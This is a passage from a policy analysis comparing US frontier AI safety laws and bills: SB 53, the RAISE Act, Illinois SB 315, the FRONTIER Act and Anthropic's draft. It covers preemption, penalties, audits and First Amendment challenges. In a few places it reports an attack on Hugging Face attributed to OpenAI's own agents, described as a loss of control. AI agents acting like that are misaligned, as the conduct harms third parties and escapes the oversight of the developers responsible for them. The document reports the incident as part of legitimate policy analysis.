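| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | $10 million per violation for breaking an emergency order, and $1 million for most other violations, counted afresh each day |
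| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | Emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce |

The federal bill is stricter on most points. Its definition of a critical safety incident leaves out the injury conditions that kept the Hugging Face attack outside SB 53, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack as a loss of control. Its spending test would also cover a start-up that had spent billions on training but earned little. Its licensed assessors would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, which the Illinois auditors don't have to do. They would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each.

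The emergency power is the closest provision in any of these texts to SB 1047's release ban. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect when the developer received it and last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

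The bill is weaker than SB 53 on misleading statements. It prohibits false information only in particular documents, such as transparency reports and registration filings, whereas SB 53 also covers a company's other statements about catastrophic risk, such as those made in an interview.

#### What would be left of the state laws

Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The word "new" might let California argue that its existing law could stay. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, which would make that argument hard to win. The ban has no end date, unlike the one in the June draft.

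States would keep some powers. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue developers under the federal act. Laws that don't single out AI developers would be exempt, so California's unfair competition and nuisance suit against OpenAI could probably continue. Whistleblower protection is outside the three preempted areas, so a safety researcher in California would probably keep the right to report a danger without being fired.

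Section 9 also doesn't mention state-written safety standards or bans on release. Read literally, it would stop California from requiring companies to publish a framework but not from requiring them to build a kill switch. It would preempt half of what Newsom's administration proposed in November, the independent testing and wider incident reporting, but might not preempt the state's baseline standards and shutdown power. Developers would argue that such rules conflict with the Secretary's emergency powers, and a court could well agree, because a federal law can preempt state rules that obstruct its purpose even if it doesn't list them.

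The July text has a timing flaw. It would block state laws immediately but give the Under Secretary 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. For up to six months, developers might have no regulator to report to, although they would still have to tell law enforcement about an imminent danger to life.

#### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care would revive the central idea of SB 1047 at the federal level. It would replace the states' approach, in which companies follow their own plans, with an external standard.

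Anthropic has argued for federal rules and for the states' right to act until those rules exist. In June it urged Congress not to block state regulation without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would override state laws on disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce, check the developers' models and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. To block a model, Commerce would have to convince a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent and met the states' thresholds for deaths or damage.

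Critics focused on the evaluators, who would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The lack of licensing would worsen the conflicts of interest in the Illinois audit, because a developer could choose among evaluators that nobody had vetted.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, since no agency other than Commerce could suspend one. The FRONTIER Act would similarly be the only way for federal officials to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophe. The more important difference is that under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary acts first and the developer then contests the order, while under Anthropic's draft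 the model stays in use until Commerce wins in court. Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite its preemption wording, which it called "not precise enough".

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text still to come, according to Targeted News Service. The July provisions may therefore change. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced in the next one. The RAISE Act and SB 315 will very likely take effect on 1 January as written.

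### Complying through an equivalent federal rule

The state laws also allow for federal rules that don't preempt them. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's incident reporting rules. The federal rule must be substantially equivalent or stricter and meant to address catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require reports to California. A developer that tells Cal OES it will follow the designated rule counts as complying with California's. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty.

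The clause covers only incident reports. A company would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports under California law, even if a federal agency demanded similar documents.

Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires an equivalent independent audit. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would almost certainly qualify, since its required contents closely match those of the audit in SB 315. Evaluation under Anthropic's draft might not qualify, because the evaluators would check models instead of a company's compliance. Federal guidance that left companies to assess themselves would clearly not qualify.

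These clauses matter only if there is a federal rule and the state laws remain in force. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override state reporting rules, so Cal OES would have no state requirement for which to designate an alternative. The clauses would be more useful if a federal agency adopted a reporting rule under its existing powers and companies wanted to file once.

### *xAI v. Bonta* and the First Amendment

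The closest court test of the frontier laws is a challenge to another California statute, AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required generative AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.

A federal district court denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the case. The judge found that xAI had described its trade secrets too generally to show that the law would expose them, and thought consumers could use information about training data. The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the case was pending when Jenner & Block described it in the spring.

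The trade secret argument would be weaker against SB 53 than it was against AB 2013. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, but AB 2013 has no such exception. A developer that didn't want to reveal how it blocks questions about pathogens could remove the passage and explain why. It could still object to filing secrets with the state, but the reports to Cal OES are only summaries and are exempt from public records requests.

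Compelled speech is a more serious problem for the states. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has let governments require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. A list of data sources fits that rule fairly well, and so do the seven basic items in a transparency report, such as a model's release date and languages. A safety framework is different because it sets out a company's judgment of how dangerous its technology could become and how much risk is acceptable. A win for California in the case over AB 2013 would not settle whether a state can require a safety framework.

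Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 would help a challenger. One blocked a California requirement that online services assess whether their products could expose children to harmful content. The other blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism. In both cases the court found that the state was forcing companies to give opinions on contested subjects, and it applied strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. The assessments in the children's case went to the attorney general rather than the public, so keeping SB 53's quarterly summaries confidential would not by itself protect them from a similar challenge.

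California's best reply is that both of those laws pressed companies to change what lawful speech people could post or see online. SB 53's disclosures concern whether a product could help someone make a nerve agent or attack a power grid, so they are closer to the safety information that governments require from drug and chemical makers. Preventing mass deaths is also about as strong a public interest as a state can claim.

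Under strict scrutiny, California would also have to show that no less restrictive rule would work. A challenger could suggest that companies send full frameworks to the attorney general instead of publishing them. California has a good answer in the Codex dispute, where a private group spotted the possible breach by reading what OpenAI had published. The duty to follow a framework is less vulnerable to challenge than the duty to publish one because it regulates what a company does. But if a court struck down the publication duty, outsiders would have no published framework to check the company's conduct against.

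The likeliest plaintiff in such a case is xAI, which has already challenged three states' AI laws in court, or a trade group, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI now wants it to be stricter. The five largest developers all published frameworks before they were required to, so none could easily argue that writing one is a heavy burden, though a company that publishes voluntarily can still object to being ordered to publish.

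## Which parts of SB 1047 survived, and why the narrower laws passed

The state laws that Congress may replace contain only part of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. California, New York and Illinois all adopted its duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents. California and Illinois also kept special protection for employees, and only Illinois kept the yearly audit. No state has a safety standard, a release ban, a shutdown requirement or duties on computing clusters.

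In the table, "kept" and "dropped" describe each state law relative to SB 1047. The EU Code was not based on that bill, so its column gives the nearest equivalent.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final text | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Developer must justify the risk as acceptable under its own criteria |
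| Release ban | Yes, if an unreasonable risk remained | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Developer must hold back a model it finds too risky |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Not required |
| Audits | Yearly, from 2026 | Dropped | Dropped | Kept, from 2028 | Outside tests of the model, with two exceptions |
| Published framework | Yes, with full access for the attorney general | Kept, without that access | Kept, without that access | Kept, from 2028; the auditor sees the full text | Full text to the AI Office; public summary only if necessary |
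| Incident reports | 72 hours | Kept for fewer events; 15 days | Kept for fewer events; 72 hours | Kept for fewer events; 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Employee protection | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Kept, mainly for safety staff | Dropped | Kept for safety staff, and for any employee who reports a violation | Suggested, not required |
| Duties on computing clusters | Identify large customers and be able to stop their work | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | None |
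| Maximum penalties | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost, after harm or imminent danger | Changed: $1 million, no harm needed | Changed: $1 million, then $3 million, no harm needed | Changed: $1 million, then $3 million, no harm needed | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
| Main new duties | | Added: transparency reports and quarterly summaries of internal risk | Added: the same, plus registration and fees | Added: the same as SB 53, plus registration | Detailed Model Report to the AI Office |

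Two of the SB 1047 provisions missing from both laws had caused some of the sharpest arguments in 2024. Phillips-Robins and Singer recall that the duty on cloud companies to monitor customers raised fears of surveillance and of competitors having to share business information. The shutdown requirement caused a dispute over its effect on open-source models.

SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's provisions for personal accountability. That bill would have required developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance and have a top executive sign a yearly statement. SB 53 requires a company to describe its internal governance but does not make any named person answerable. CSIS suggests that lawmakers were reluctant to impose personal accountability and that companies resisted it.

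### What one broken promise would cost

Company B, from the SB 53 example, has $2 billion in revenue and trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the computing cost $200 million. Suppose its framework promised that an outside laboratory would test whether the model helps people make biological weapons, but Company B released the model without the test. Suppose also that a court counts this as one violation and imposes the maximum penalty.

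| Rules | First violation | Later violation | When the penalty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $20 million | $60 million | Only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent danger to the public |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | Since January 2026, with no harm needed |
| RAISE Act | $1 million | $3 million | From January 2027, with no harm needed |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million | From January 2028, when the duty to follow a framework starts; no harm needed |
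| EU AI Act | $60 million | $60 million | Since August 2026, if the skipped test also breaches the Act |

The SB 1047 figures are 10% and 30% of $200 million. The percentage penalty would have been zero if the untested model hurt nobody and created no imminent danger, although the attorney general could have asked a court to order the test. The law firm Pillsbury gives the two percentages in its takeaways without saying that they required harm or imminent danger, which makes the bill look harsher than it was.

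The European figure is 3% of the company's $2 billion revenue, so it grows with revenue, whereas SB 1047's penalty would have grown with the cost of the model. A company with $100 billion in revenue and the same $200 million model would face up to $3 billion in Europe, but its maximum for a first violation under SB 1047 would still have been $20 million.

SB 53 deters a company from skipping a test better than SB 1047 would have only if skipping it is unlikely to lead to harm. If the chance of harm is 5%, SB 1047's $20 million penalty has an expected cost of $1 million, the same as SB 53's. Below 5%, a company that is sure of getting caught would expect to pay more under SB 53. Once all three state laws are fully in force in 2028, a first violation of each could cost $3 million in total, which raises the break-even chance to 15%.

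Most skipped tests probably harm nobody, so SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 for an ordinary lapse, though SB 1047 is stricter when a lapse causes harm. But SB 53's $1 million penalty is 0.05% of Company B's revenue. A company that wanted to save two months before a launch could treat the penalty as a cost of doing business, and would worry more about bad publicity.

### Where the new laws are weaker and where they are stronger

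The biggest loss from SB 1047 is an outside judgment of how safe a model must be. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to vetted organisations, rather than releasing it to the public, because the model could find software vulnerabilities. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision and that a different company might have chosen otherwise. Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have gone to court to stop such a release.

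Two months later, on 12 June, the federal government did restrict Mythos, using export controls to block access for people who were not US citizens. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, and the two actions together amounted to a de facto licensing scheme. The federal government can therefore delay a model, but through improvised measures unrelated to the state laws.

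SB 53 makes a developer's published commitments binding, as SB 1047 would have done by requiring developers to implement their protocols "as written". SB 1047 would also have required protocols to be specific enough for an outsider to check, which might have prevented the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 adds a fine for breaking a commitment even if no one has been hurt.

SB 1047's ban on dangerous models would also have applied to most internal use. SB 53 has no such ban, but it gives California a summary of internal risks every three months. The state gets more regular information about unreleased models than it would have from SB 1047's yearly statement of compliance, but the summaries don't stop a company from reporting a serious risk and carrying on.

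#### The line between large and small developers

Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models. Its successors kept the 10^26-operation threshold and added a $500 million revenue test, so on this point the law he signed was narrower than the bill he had vetoed. Company A, the developer with $300 million in revenue in the SB 53 example, would have had all of SB 1047's duties if its training run cost more than $100 million. Under SB 53 it has light duties and faces no civil penalty for ignoring them.

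SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in one respect, because it has no minimum training cost and so also covers large models that were cheap to train.

CSIS thinks a clause on risky smaller developers in the July 2025 draft of SB 53 could have eased Newsom's concern, but legislators removed it before the bill reached him.

Industry groups have made the same complaint as the veto message. The Computer & Communications Industry Association objected in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that small firms can build models as capable and risky as those of large developers. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing frontier models, and that developers can't be expected to manage risk alone. This is a good argument for rules on hospitals and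 banks that use AI, but a weaker one against frontier laws, because a hospital regulator can't stop a member of the public from asking a chatbot for help with a pathogen.

### Is transparency the right place to start?

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends the states' choice in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He argues that mandated transparency is "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

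Ziosi and colleagues give a related reason, which they call an evidence dilemma. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. They don't want it to be California's final law on frontier AI, and they list the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research among the issues the state still has to address.

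The law's first year gives this argument mixed support. A watchdog group could challenge OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex because the company's promises were public. But the attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's reporting channel, which was supposed to supply evidence about failures. The public learned about that attack from the victim, OpenAI's voluntary reports, outside researchers and a state investigation under older laws.

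Americans for Responsible Innovation disagrees, objecting that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate and that none of the proposals at the time would change this. It adds that all three leading developers have recently retreated from their safety commitments or found ways around them, and that no outside standard stopped them. It is right about existing state law. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors, however, would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, which would address at least part of the objection about proposals.

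Some people who welcome the state laws also want stronger measures. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the accountability in the Illinois law "real, if modest" and urges other states to set substantive standards for an adequate framework. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, goes further and proposes an independent "crash test" of the models themselves, in which federal officials and outside experts, rather than the company, would decide how much risk is acceptable.

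The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves buyers to judge them. Disclosure may not be enough here, though. An investor who reads a bad prospectus can decline to invest, but someone who dies in an epidemic that a model helped cause may never have used the model or had reason to read its transparency report. Disclosure protects that person only if somebody else, such as a journalist, an attorney general or a large customer, reads the report and can act on it.

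Bailey's argument supports publishing frameworks better than it supports waiting for standards. Publication has already exposed one possible breach. But SB 1047 also let each company write its own protocol, so a safety standard doesn't have to prescribe technical methods that soon go out of date. More disclosure of the same kind also won't solve the problem of OpenAI's move from "safeguards against misalignment" to "appropriate safety mitigations".

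### Why the governors signed

Legislators in both California and New York were willing to pass stronger bills. The California Senate approved the final text of SB 1047 by 29 votes to 9. A year later it approved the final text of the much milder SB 53 by nearly the same margin, 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with the release ban still in it. The narrower laws succeeded because governors would sign them.

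In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also called governors "incredibly important" and said OpenAI's lobbyists had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through them. He thought Newsom and Hochul worried that an overly strict law would hurt their states' chances of profiting from AI. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, denied that any one stakeholder engineers the governor's decisions. Lehane has reason to exaggerate OpenAI's influence and Newsom's office has reason to play it down, but the texts did change in the direction OpenAI wanted.

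#### Narrower content

The laws passed mainly because they were narrower. Hochul threatened to veto New York's bill or replace it with California's text, and signed it after legislators agreed to remove the safety standard and the release ban. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" in which the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards SB 53 after it became the benchmark.

Newsom's stated reasons fit this explanation less well, because his veto message did not criticise the main provisions that SB 53 later dropped or reduced. *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risks, attributes the veto to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbying. The nonprofit is hardly neutral, but its account fits the cuts in SB 53 better than the veto message does.

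Illinois is the exception. Its law imposes more duties than California's, yet it passed both houses by wide margins, so a bill evidently didn't have to be as light as SB 53 to become law in 2026. According to CSIS, Virginia and Connecticut had also recently enacted versions of independent verification, so audits no longer looked like an experiment limited to California.

#### The working group's authority

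Newsom had chosen the working group himself, which made its advice awkward for him to reject. Wiener added the transparency rules about three weeks after the group published its final report, which also suggests that the group influenced the bill. The newsletter gave the bill's reliance on the group's recommendations as one reason to expect SB 53 to do better than SB 1047.

But legislators did not follow all of the group's recommendations. They kept training compute as the main test despite its warning, and SB 53 has no safe harbor for outside researchers. The recommendations that survived were mostly ones companies could accept. New York and Illinois had no comparable group, so California's group influenced legislation there through the text of SB 53. Its report probably gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign SB 53, but it might not have saved a bill with SB 1047's release ban.

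#### Support and opposition from companies

The industry was split over both bills. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and NetChoice and other groups asked for a veto. Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and other trade groups, including CCIA, wanted amendments.

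CCIA also asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. It complained that the bill gave no criteria for an appropriate safeguard, and Hochul later made much the same point about specificity in her signing memorandum. CCIA's claim that developers would be liable for what third parties did with their models was weaker, because the June 2025 bill counted such harm only in narrow circumstances.

OpenAI changed its position the most. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told Politico that the company had worked to weaken both Californian bills and had pressed Hochul to align New York's law with California's. OpenAI had also subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53. PPC Land reported that in April 2026 an OpenAI representative testified for a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have shielded AI companies from liability for mass casualties. By late May the company had endorsed SB 315,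 which includes audits. MultiState calls this "a sudden change of heart". Calvin said he was pleasantly surprised, as he had expected OpenAI to push for an Illinois law without audits.

"Reverse federalism" is OpenAI's plan to build a national standard out of matching state laws. Lehane told Politico that he had modelled it on the technology industry's data privacy campaign, in which lobbyists secured near-identical state laws while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as giveaways, particularly because they stopped people from suing over violations. The three frontier laws also leave penalties to the state.

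Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, lists the elements he wants state laws to share: a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warns against "policy creep" beyond these and thinks federal experts should handle highly technical reviews. The post is dated 15 July, two days after the attack on Hugging Face peaked and five days before OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. Five weeks later, OpenAI asked California to go beyond the shared elements by requiring stronger monitoring and security during development. It also backed AB 1864, a California bill on biological threats from AI, according to Forkast.

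The industry's political spending continued despite company endorsements. Politico reported that super PACs (political spending groups) backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature. Leading the Future, a network that OpenAI president Greg Brockman helps fund, had spent well over $1 million against the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's lead sponsor.

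SB 53 passed despite OpenAI's lobbying and the trade groups' objections, so company support was not necessary for a law to pass, though it may have determined what the laws contained. California dropped audits amid industry opposition, while Illinois kept them with OpenAI's endorsement. Even there, the Center for American Entrepreneurship, which represents start-ups, objected in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) that nobody yet had the infrastructure to carry out credible audits.

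#### The lack of a federal law

The lack of a federal frontier AI law can't by itself explain why Newsom signed SB 53, because there was no such law in 2024 either, when he vetoed SB 1047. It did give state legislators a reason to keep trying, and the Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws in July 2025 removed the most immediate threat to their work.

The gap had a larger effect on the companies. Lehane said he had always thought the question was "what kind" of regulation California and New York would adopt, not whether they would regulate. For a company that expects rules anyway, three similar laws cost less to comply with than three different ones, and a moderate law that others copy may prevent a stricter one. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that, with federal legislation unlikely soon, the three states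 have effectively created a national compliance standard.

OpenAI would still prefer a federal law. In a June 2026 blueprint for Congress, it lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the existing building blocks of a national framework.
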